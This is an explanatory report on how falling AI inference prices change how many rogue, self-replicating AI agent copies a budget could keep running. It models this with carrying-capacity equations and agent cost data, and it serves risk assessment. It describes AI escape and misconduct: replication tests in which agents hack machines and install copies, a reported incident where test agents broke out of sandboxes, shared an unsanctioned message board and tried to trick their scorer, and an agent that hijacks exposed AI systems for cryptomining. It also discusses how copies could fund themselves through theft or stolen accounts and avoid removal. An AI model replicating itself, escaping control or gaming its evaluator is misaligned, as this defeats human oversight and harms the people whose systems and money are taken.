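# Falling inference prices and the number of rogue AI copies a budget can sustain

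## What is a rogue AI population, and what limits its size?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run without the authority of any developer, owner or operator. Because nobody provides for these agents, they have to pay for or steal the computing power they run on. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests, in 2025, it warned that self-copying agents might be anything from a minor annoyance, like a stubborn spam bot, to a source of costly cyberattacks.

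The number of agents such a group could contain depends partly on the cost of running each one, which has been falling fast. If the group's income stays the same, a lower cost means more agents. It is less clear whether a lower cost could also start self-sustaining growth without a new or better model. That depends largely on what was keeping the population small.

As of mid-October 2026, nobody seems to have documented a population that sustains itself this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that month that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Claims about how large such a population would get are therefore conditional on one arising.

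### Models, agents and the machines they run on

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Copying the file costs very little. Running the model costs more, because chips have to do arithmetic with the weights for every piece of text it reads or writes. This work is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word.

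An agent is a model connected to a program that lets it browse the web, run code or make payments, and keep working towards a goal over many steps. Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. A rogue agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, but one built on a closed model must either get the weights out of the developer's servers or depend on access that the developer can cut off.

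An agent can rent, steal or seize computing power. Renting means paying a cloud company or a model provider like any other customer. Stealing means using someone else's account, so the account holder gets the bill. Seizing means breaking into a machine and running a model directly on it. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere have built a prototype that seizes machines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, described it as a computer virus that runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the machines it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect more.

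Who pays also affects who can switch the agent off. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, made this point in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. An agent on outside hardware either pays the provider like an ordinary customer or runs at the expense of people who don't know it is there.

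### What counts as a copy

Measuring a population's size requires a rule for counting its members. Crawley and Tanaka proposed one in *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026). They count active AI systems, adding a system only when it begins to take part in the population and can contribute to later attempts to add more. Here, a copy means one such system, a running agent with its model, tools and computing power that can act and help start others. N is the number of copies running at a given time.

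Under this rule, an agent that copies its weights onto a thousand hard disks does not increase N. Breaking into a machine or moving an existing agent to a new server does not increase N either, unless it results in an additional active system. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one copy if they act as one system. A new copy need not be a clone, so N goes up by one if an agent recruits an AI system that was already running for some other purpose.

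Crawley and Tanaka took the idea partly from the study of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under common control. Botnet researchers distinguish machines that have only been compromised from those that have joined the network. The same distinction matters for AI because only working members can make the population grow. But the rule is hard to apply from outside. A defender who finds stolen weights on a server may not know whether an agent ever ran there or whether it could have started another.

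The count is also a poor guide to the computing bill unless the copies are alike. A controller with fifty subagents counts as one copy, but it may use fifty times as many tokens as a lone agent. Crawley and Tanaka therefore hold the mix of models, tools and budgets fixed as N changes, so that an average copy means the same thing at every population size. Any estimate of how many copies a budget can support needs a similar assumption.

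### Carrying capacity

Ecologists have long dealt with populations that grow quickly while they are small and then level off. Deer on an island multiply until there is no longer enough grass for more of them. The number that the island can feed is its carrying capacity, written K, and the standard way to describe the levelling off is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the speed at which the population changes. The growth rate r is the number of new members each existing member adds per year while resources are plentiful. For AI copies, it is easier to let r count only additions and to treat shutdowns separately. The term in brackets slows growth as the population rises. It is close to 1 when N is far below K, so growth is nearly exponential, and it falls to zero as N reaches K.

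As an invented example, let r be 0.5 a year, so that every two copies start one more each year, and let K be 1,000. With 10 copies running, the population grows by about 5 a year. Growth peaks at 125 a year when there are 500 copies, and falls back to about 5 a year at 990. At 1,200 copies, the population would shrink at a rate of 120 a year. A higher r would bring the population to 1,000 sooner, but it would still stop there.

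The two quantities therefore measure different things. Cheaper computing might affect either one, but its link to K is more direct. Copies need chips and electricity, and usually somebody has to pay for both. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents could support themselves financially, lists the expenses as inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and the money wasted on failed attempts. Their total for one copy over a year is its running cost, c. If the population takes in R a year, by earning or by theft, it can keep K = R/c copies running.

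This formula fits seized machines less well. A rogue population that relies on them is limited by the number of machines that are both powerful enough to run the model and poorly defended enough to take over. A household device may be easy to break into but useless for a model that needs several data-centre chips. Inference efficiency still matters, because a model that needs less computing per task could fit on more machines.

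Unlike deer, which do not make their island bigger, copies that earn or steal money add to the R that supports them, so K may rise with N. The equation also assumes that a population's growth slows smoothly as it nears the limit, but copies with savings could grow beyond the number their income supports and then shut down together when the money ran out.

### Running out of resources, or losing copies to removal

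A nuisance population is a rogue AI population that does limited harm and stays at a roughly constant size. Its size may stay constant because it has run out of resources, so that it already runs every copy it can afford and can start another only when one stops. Or it may have resources to spare while defenders shut copies down as fast as new ones appear. Qu and colleagues distinguish the same two obstacles for a self-supporting agent, whose income has to cover its costs and whose new instances have to come online faster than existing ones are shut down.

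Removals do not easily explain why a population would stay level for long. In Crawley and Tanaka's simplest case, the copies work independently and resources never run short. In each interval, every copy makes one attempt to add others, which has a probability q of success, and a success adds κ new copies on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members in each interval. The expected population grows exponentially if κq is larger than μ and shrinks towards zero if it is smaller. It stays level only if the two are exactly equal, which would be a coincidence and would not last if replication or removal became any more effective.

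For the balance to last, the loss rate has to rise as the population grows. This seems plausible, because more copies leave more traces and give defenders more reason to look for them. Crawley and Tanaka mention increased detection as a reason to let μ vary with N, although they keep it constant in their model.

Putting such losses into the logistic equation shows how much the cause matters. Write m for the loss rate, the fraction of copies lost in a year, and suppose that it rises in proportion to the population, so that m = hN. The equation becomes dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN², and the population settles where

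1/N = 1/K + h/r

This example uses the invented values from before, r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, and assumes that each additional copy raises the yearly loss rate by half a percentage point (h = 0.005). The population then settles at about 91. Doubling K to 2,000, as would happen if the running cost halved and takings stayed the same, raises it to about 95. If defenders were a hundred times less responsive (h = 0.00005), the population would settle at about 909 with K at 1,000 and about 1,667 with K at 2,000.

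Both populations would look stable to someone who could see only the number of copies. Copies that stop because they cannot pay suggest that a shortage of resources limits the population, while unspent money or idle machines suggest that removals limit it. This illustration assumes that r and h do not change with price, though cheaper inference might also help copies spread or help defenders find them.

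### The record to October 2026

Most of the evidence concerns the ability to replicate, which bears on r. RepliBench divides that ability into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, getting the model running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new machines. AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. With ten attempts per task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they never passed the identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would last.

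AISI tested the components separately and did not claim that a model which passed every test could replicate in the real world. Its results are from 2025, and later tests have combined more of the steps. Palisade Research, a security research group, had agents break into remote computers, install a working copy of a model and let that copy repeat the process. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. However, the target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack.

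Palisade also fed its measurements into a simulator, in which one of Anthropic's Opus models produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumed an unlimited supply of targets, which makes K infinite in the logistic equation. The figure is therefore an estimate of how fast copies might spread before anything runs short, not of how many could keep running. Palisade called the figure an upper limit.

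Anthropic's tests, published on 12 October 2026, dealt with much poorer hardware, namely smart appliances and off-brand television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic thought small models might replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the past rate, and expected any such spread to be slow.

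The best-known case outside the laboratory is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when the agents coordinated a break-in that lasted several days. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the incident on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely, had been sharing an unsanctioned message board. The agents spent much of their effort trying to trick the program that scored the test.

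This was a large group of agents doing things nobody had authorised, but OpenAI was running them and supplying their computing power, so they never had to cover their own costs. Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as a case of agents recruiting AI systems that were already running, which would raise N under their rule. The incident is therefore somewhat relevant to how a population adds members, but barely relevant to how many members it could support without a sponsor.

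Some security experts reject the word "rogue" here. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test. His argument is about motive, but a population is rogue when nobody with authority is running it. Someone with authority was running these agents, so they were not a rogue population, regardless of their motives.

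The other incidents that companies had disclosed by early August also arose during tests of hacking ability, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, but only the Hugging Face agents had broken out of their environment. In the rest, the testers had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose. Detection took at least several days and sometimes months, which suggests that rogue copies may not be removed quickly. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, accepts that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but still classes full escape as hypothetical.

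The closest thing to a self-funding population is a criminal operation that the security company Symantec observed through a decoy system. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that someone had built an agent to find exposed AI systems, take them over and install software that mines cryptocurrency, with the victims paying for the computing. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, in a mode labelled "Skynet". Symantec thought the operation was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next".

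That is close to the loop a rogue population would need, but human operators started the agents and stood to collect the proceeds, so the agents still had someone in charge of them. It is also unknown whether Skynet sustained itself, as it was designed to. Symantec logged more than 127,000 requests to its decoy from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but did not say how many systems Skynet had taken over or how many of those recruited others.

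## How many copies can a budget keep running?

Using K = R/c requires a figure for the running cost, c. Researchers have measured the inference part of this cost in some detail. An agent's inference bill depends on how many tokens it uses and on the price of each kind of token.

### Why agents pay so much for input

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reads a prompt and writes a short reply, which is usually a command to a tool, such as to run a program or open a web page. The agent's software then adds the reply and the tool's output to the prompt and sends it all back, because the model has no other record of earlier turns. The model therefore rereads the opening instructions, and everything added since, on every turn.

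Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, show how quickly this adds up. If the fixed instructions take up S tokens and each turn adds m tokens on average, an agent that resends everything for k turns uses about

kS + mk(k − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Take an invented agent with 10,000 tokens of instructions that adds 2,000 tokens per turn. It uses 2.95 million input tokens over 50 turns and 10.9 million over 100, so twice as many turns need nearly four times as much input.

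If this agent writes 500 tokens per turn, it writes only 25,000 tokens over 50 turns. Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model has to produce them one at a time, but the difference in price is much smaller than the difference in quantity. In February 2026 MiniMax, an AI developer, priced the faster version of its M2.5 model at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens. At those prices the 50 turns would cost about 95 cents, with 89 cents for input and 6 cents for output.

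When a prompt begins with text that the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse the earlier work, which is known as caching, and typically charges about a tenth of the normal input price for that text. If a share h of the input comes from the cache, the average price of input is 1 − 0.9h times the list price. In the invented example, h is 0.96, and caching cuts the bill for 50 turns from 95 cents to about 18.

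The caching discount is easy to lose. The new prompt has to match the old one from the first token, so a changing timestamp near the top of the instructions would keep everything after it from matching. Caches also expire, sometimes within minutes. A rogue copy that kept losing its accounts and moving to new providers would probably pay full price to process its history after each move.

### What agents cost in practice

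In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as models that only answered questions about code. The researchers broke down costs by token type for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached input was the largest cost at every stage of the work, even at its discounted price.

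Other prices and cache rates can split the cost more evenly between input and output. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, recorded 2,700 runs of another model, Kimi K3, in which about 96% of the input came from the cache. Output made up less than 3% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. A typical run cost 12 cents at the lowest reasoning setting and 56 cents at the highest, so a population could run almost five times as many task attempts at the lowest setting on the same income.

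Failed attempts add to the cost. When Bai's team compared the tasks that every model solved with the tasks that every model failed, the models generally used more tokens on the failures. The increase was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task, so they keep searching and rereading. Chance also affects the cost, and two runs of the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

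The choice of model makes a larger difference. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same tools and instructions for 1,514 tasks that involved finding and analysing data. The table shows the prices they found on 6 October 2026, the average cost per task, and each model's average score across the study's five benchmarks.

| Model | Price per million tokens (fresh input / cached input / output) | Cost per task | Average score |
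|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $1 / $50 | $8.46 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | $1.49 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $0.60 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 / $0.03 / $2.50 | $0.39 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $0.34 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $0.25 / $15 | $0.095 | 21% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | $0.06 / $0.01 / $0.40 | $0.055 | 15% |

Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. Sonnet's tokens are mostly half the price of Opus's, yet Sonnet cost more than twice as much per task. Astra cost 14 times as much as Opus for about the same score, and the true gap may be wider because the study recorded no cache discount for the Claude models.

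A cheap attempt is also worth less if it usually fails. GLM-4.7-Flash cost about 1/150 as much per task as Astra, but it got most of the tasks wrong. Dividing cost by score gives a rough price per correct answer of about 40 cents for GLM, 90 cents for Opus and $12 for Astra. By this measure, GLM's cost advantage over Opus shrinks from elevenfold to about twofold, before counting the effort of working out which answers are correct.

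The software around the model also affects the cost. Ali and colleagues, who work for the software company Writer, ran 22 tasks on six models with the company's old agent software and then its new one. The average cost fell from 21 cents to 12, and the quality of the work stayed about the same. This is a company's small study of its own product, but caching and shorter histories would plausibly produce such savings. If a rogue population cut its whole running cost by the same proportion, its budget could support 75% more copies with no change in the model or token prices.

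### A worked example at $1 an hour

MiniMax advertised M2.5 as costing $1 to run continuously for an hour, which Qu and colleagues quote as a sign of how cheap agents are becoming. The claim assumes 100 output tokens per second. At that rate, output alone would cost 86 cents an hour, leaving enough for only about 450,000 tokens of fresh input. An agent that keeps resending its history would need far more input.

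MiniMax's own coding test offers a check on its figure of $1 an hour. M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens per task and took 22.8 minutes, or about 9.3 million tokens an hour. If 2% of these were output, an hour would cost about $3.20 without caching, or about 84 cents if 95% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the price. So $1 an hour is a reasonable round number for an efficient agent on a cheap model, even though MiniMax arrived at it differently.

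A copy that runs all year at $1 an hour costs $8,760, so revenue of $1 million a year could keep about 114 copies running. The lower costs in the next table are illustrative.

| Fall in running cost | Cost per hour | Cost per copy per year | Copies sustained by $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $8,760 | 114 |
| By a factor of 1.3 | $0.77 | $6,738 | 148 |
| By a factor of 3 | $0.33 | $2,920 | 342 |
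| By a factor of 10 | $0.10 | $876 | 1,142 |

These numbers hold only if the whole running cost falls at the same rate as the price of inference, and the cost of servers, outside tools and payment fees may not. If those made up 10 cents of the original dollar and stayed at 10 cents, a tenfold fall in the price of inference would reduce the hourly cost to 19 cents. The population could then sustain about 601 copies instead of 1,142.

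In the example, every copy also works around the clock. A copy waiting for a reply or a payment uses no tokens if its software is well designed, so the same income could support about 457 copies that each worked six hours a day. The larger population would do no more work in total, but it might be harder to remove if its copies ran in more places.

Harder work can cost much more than $1 an hour. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimated what agents cost for each hour of work they saved a human software engineer. At each model's most economical task length, the cost ranged from 40 cents to $40. The cost for OpenAI's o3 rose to $350 near the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time, though Ord suspected the price data for OpenAI's models were too high. These figures cannot replace the $1 figure, because the models are now old and the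 estimates are per hour of human work rather than per hour of running time. But they do suggest that copies attempting the hardest tasks they could manage would cost much more to run than copies doing routine work.

K = R/c assumes that all the copies share one fund. If each copy had to cover its costs from its own earnings, a run of expensive failures could shut some copies down while others had money to spare. A shared digital wallet would spread such losses across the copies, but as Qu's team point out, it would also let whoever controlled the wallet cut off funding to every copy.

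### Income, one-off sums and seized machines

The calculation so far applies to a yearly income, which supports a standing number of copies for as long as the income lasts.

A one-off sum, such as the proceeds of a single theft, buys a fixed amount of running time. At $8,760 per copy per year, $1 million buys about 114 copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year. The population could spend the money on 114 copies for a year, about 1,370 copies for a month or 11 copies for a decade. If it waited until the running cost fell to a third of that, the same sum would buy 342 copy-years, but the copies would get nothing done in the meantime and the authorities might freeze the money.

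Steadily falling costs would make a one-off sum last a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of running a copy falls by two-thirds at the end of every year. One copy would cost $8,760 in the first year, $2,920 in the second and $973 in the third, and the total would never exceed $13,140, however long it ran. A population with $1 million could then keep 76 copies running indefinitely without earning anything. But costs won't fall at that rate forever, and even a small recurring fee that never fell would eventually exhaust the money.

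A stolen cloud account works in much the same way. The budget is whatever the copies can spend before they reach the account's limit or somebody notices. An account with $50,000 of unused credit would buy about 5.7 copy-years at $1 an hour, and more if the provider cut its prices.

The number of AI copies that can run on seized machines depends on the machines' capacity, not on the price of computing. Suppose a rogue population has seized 900 home computers that are too small to run its model and 100 servers that can run 20 copies each, so it can run 2,000 copies in total. Halving cloud prices would not change that total, but better serving software (the programs that run a model on chips) would raise it to 4,000 if it doubled the number of copies per server.

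### The minimum hardware for one copy

A customer can buy a few cents' worth of tokens from a provider, but a population that runs a model itself needs enough hardware for the whole model. All of the weights normally have to fit in the machine's memory before it can produce tokens at a useful speed. Rogue copies could run MiniMax's M2.5 themselves because it is an open-weight model, and MiniMax publishes instructions for running it.

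Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the models that Bai and colleagues tested, has 480 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 480 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill six H100s and leave no room for the agent's conversation. In practice, the first copy would need a server with eight. The model uses only about 35 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters.

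Once the weights are in memory, many copies can share them. Reading the weights takes much of the time in each step, and the chips can use one reading to produce the next token in many conversations at once. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens cost the owner of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips about 6 cents when each user gets 43 tokens per second. At 81 tokens per second they cost 17 cents, because the rack can't serve as many users at that speed.

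K therefore rises in steps for a population that rents whole servers. Suppose that a suitable server costs $20 an hour, or $175,200 a year, and can run 50 copies. With $1 million a year, the population could rent five servers and run 250 copies, at 40 cents an hour each if the servers were full. With $150,000 a year, it couldn't keep even one server running all year. A fall in the server's price by a factor of 1.3, to about $134,800 a year, would be enough to take the poorer population from no copies to 50.

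### Earlier estimates

Older estimates of how many AI copies could exist usually started from computing power instead of money. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considered a future AI system that could do any intellectual job a person can do remotely. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a combined 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so Karnofsky concluded that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

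Karnofsky's figure of roughly 300 million copy-years is a one-off budget for a developer that already has the chips. He took his inputs from a report that tried to forecast AI progress by comparison with the human brain, and he envisioned the system arriving around 2036. The figure is useful for thinking about what might happen if AI systems gained control of a leading developer's computers. It is of little use for estimating how many copies could run if they had to pay for their own computing, since 300 million copies at $1 an hour each would cost about $2.6 trillion a year.

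## How fast is a fixed level of AI ability getting cheaper?

The $1 an hour figure is for an efficient agent on a cheap model at 2026 prices. If the same quality of work cost 20 cents an hour a year later, the same income could support five times as many copies. How soon that happens depends on how fast the price at fixed capability falls, meaning the lowest price of any model on the market that reaches a given test score. Published estimates range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

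### Measuring the price

The usual method is to choose a test and a score, find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and fit a trend to the prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this for six tests in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One was GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023. The table lists the models that later scored at least 33% at a new low price.

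| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The trend uses the logarithm of the price, because a price that falls by the same proportion every year then follows a straight line:

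log P = a − bt

P is the price, t is the time in years, and the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. Epoch's fitted line drops from about $53 to about 8 cents over these 21 months, or roughly 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices in the table gives about 27-fold a year. Both figures average over an uneven decline, nearly all of which had happened by May 2024. The price hardly moved in the following seven months. The required score was also low, since guessing alone would get about 25% of the questions right.

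For other tests and scores, Epoch's estimates ran from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Near the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of programming exercises fell from $3.25 to 12 cents in 18 months. In the steepest case, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. That is a fall of about 60-fold, and extending the fitted trend to a full year gives roughly 900-fold. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. The same caution applies to the newsletter headline in Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*, which said the cost of GPT-5.4's level of ability fell 13-fold in four months. At that rate, the fall over a full year would be more than 2,000-fold, which is unlikely.

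All of these figures are for a buyer who switches to the cheapest suitable model as soon as it appears. Each row in the table is a different model, so a rogue population would have to keep replacing the model its copies run on to get the whole saving. Buyers who don't switch can overpay by a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task on a general test of ability run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point higher and cost about three times as much.

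### Three later estimates

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated what it cost to run a whole test, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer for them. They covered three tests between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA Diamond, a mathematics competition called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, and fitted this equation to the rest:

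log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

The logit, ln(y/(1 − y)) for a score y, spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman with a new estimate that also counts the tokens each model uses. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report uses five tests of mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles, with data from 2023 onwards. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 could get 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions right for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

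Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined results from 64 tests into one capability score for each model that had enough results. Zhu then used a hedonic regression, a method that statistical agencies also use for products whose quality changes quickly, such as computers. It estimates how much buyers pay for extra capability, and then how much the price of the same capability changes each month. The table uses figures from the paper's November 2026 revision.

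| Source | Period | What the estimate prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test run at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2023 to 2026 | The cheapest way to reach a score, counting tokens used | 13-fold |
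| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens at constant capability, across the market | 1.7-fold (1.4- to 2.4-fold with other methods) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls much faster when that level is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Epoch's 2026 study, the cost fell by about 66% a quarter when a level was new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, these rates would reduce the cost about 75-fold and just under 5-fold, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

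One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its competitors catch up. Epoch suggested this but did not test it. If a rogue population ran a modest, widely available model, the price of that level of ability would probably have already passed the stage when it falls fastest.

The estimates also depend on the period they cover. Epoch's 2025 study reached back to the first commercial language models, when developers could still make many easy savings. Gundlach and colleagues started in April 2024 and gave the later start as one reason for their lower estimate. Zhu's main estimate starts later still, in January 2025. Half of the decline after that date came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. But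 Zhu's later start does not explain the whole gap, since Epoch's 2026 study covers the same months as part of a longer period and still arrives at 13-fold a year.

The set of models studied affects the measured price decline more than whether Zhu tracks the whole market or only the cheapest capable model. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, its price per token fell 1.6-fold a year for a middling level and 2.3-fold for a higher one. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the price at constant capability fell about 7-fold a year, or more than 20-fold when weighted by usage. These models all came from one marketplace, so the result may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that an average over everything on sale can miss much of what active buyers save.

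The price of reaching a given test score can fall faster than the price of useful work, because developers may tune a model to a well-known test, or the test's questions may leak into the training data. Zhu checked the tests that connect older and newer models on the capability scale, and six of the nine that could be checked showed signs consistent with leaks. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in one version of the analysis it cut the yearly fall from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold, because the rate depends on how much better each new model is, not only on which model is better.

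List prices also differ from what customers pay, because they leave out caching discounts and private deals. They can differ from providers' costs too, since a provider may sell at a loss to win customers or keep prices high while its own costs fall. A copy that buys tokens benefits from any price cut, but a population that rents chips and runs its own model gains nothing when a provider cuts token prices only by accepting a lower profit margin.

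### From tokens to completed tasks

The number of tokens used per task has both risen and fallen. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, became common during the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Some cost less per token than older models but more per test because they used so many more tokens, so token prices made progress look faster than it was.

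Later models sometimes do the same work for less money even though their tokens cost more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that both solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at its low reasoning setting. The total cost fell about threefold, although an index of token prices would have shown an increase because the newer model's tokens were roughly three times as expensive.

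An agent that has to earn its keep needs to know what a finished job costs, not what a token costs:

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Suppose a hypothetical AI copy earns $1 for each job it completes. It uses a million tokens per attempt at 30 cents per million and succeeds half the time, so each completed job costs 60 cents and leaves 40 cents of profit. If it switched to a model with tokens at half the price but needed four times as many, with the same success rate, a completed job would cost $1.20 and the copy would lose money. A model with tokens at twice the price that needed only a fifth as many would cut the cost to 24 cents. A fall in token prices is therefore weak evidence that the copy can survive unless its token use and success rate are also known.

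Agent tests show how far the cost of an attempt can differ from the cost of a completed task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long computer tasks, reports an average of $48.40 per attempt for 94 minutes of model time, or about $31 an hour. The whole test cost about $285 to run with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, more than 100 times as much. The difference per solved task was smaller, at 44-fold ($19 against $838), because Astra solved more of the tasks. The cheaper model could not do some of those tasks at all, so a rogue copy could not always save money by choosing it.

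Ideally, a measure of agent costs would follow the price of completed tasks over time, and Zhu tried to build one. The central estimates were a rise of 36% a year in a series starting in April 2025, a rise of 120% in one starting in September 2025, and a fall of 38% in one starting in March 2026. The series also differed in method, and each was compatible with either a rise or a fall. The main difficulty was that Artificial Analysis had counted each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a per-task result that Zhu withdrew in the revision. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's 2026 study, so they cannot confirm or refute Epoch's 13-fold figure.

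### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as a fixed level of ability got cheaper. Both trends are possible because the best model's score changes over time. If inference became ten times cheaper but a slightly better score took a hundred times as much inference, the new record would cost ten times as much as the old one.

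Reasoning models made this trade easier, since a developer can often raise a score by having the model reason for longer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how accuracy on many tasks improves with spending, and how the price of any given accuracy then drops quickly.

Progress on a fixed budget depends on the kind of work. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the improvement over time that Gundlach and colleagues measured was associated with higher spending, and the best score within a limited budget had levelled off. In mathematics, much more of the progress reached cheap models. A model that cost 10 cents to run on the AIME questions did about as well as a $1 model had about three months earlier.

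A rogue population could use lower prices to run more copies if last year's level of ability were enough. But each copy might cost more every year if the population needed the best models, perhaps because its targets or competitors used them.

### What the evidence supports for agents

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a model answers questions. None of the five tests behind Epoch's 13-fold estimate involves the kind of work an agent would do for money, such as fixing software or running a server. Of the estimates here, only the one for SWE-bench Verified comes close to covering such work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given score on that test fell 4.7-fold a year among models that offered a new combination of price and score, and 1.6-fold a year among all the models they had.

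The 4.7-fold estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half each year. It also has a weakness that matters for agents: cached input made up a significant part of the cost, but the researchers had no record of past cache prices and used current ones throughout.

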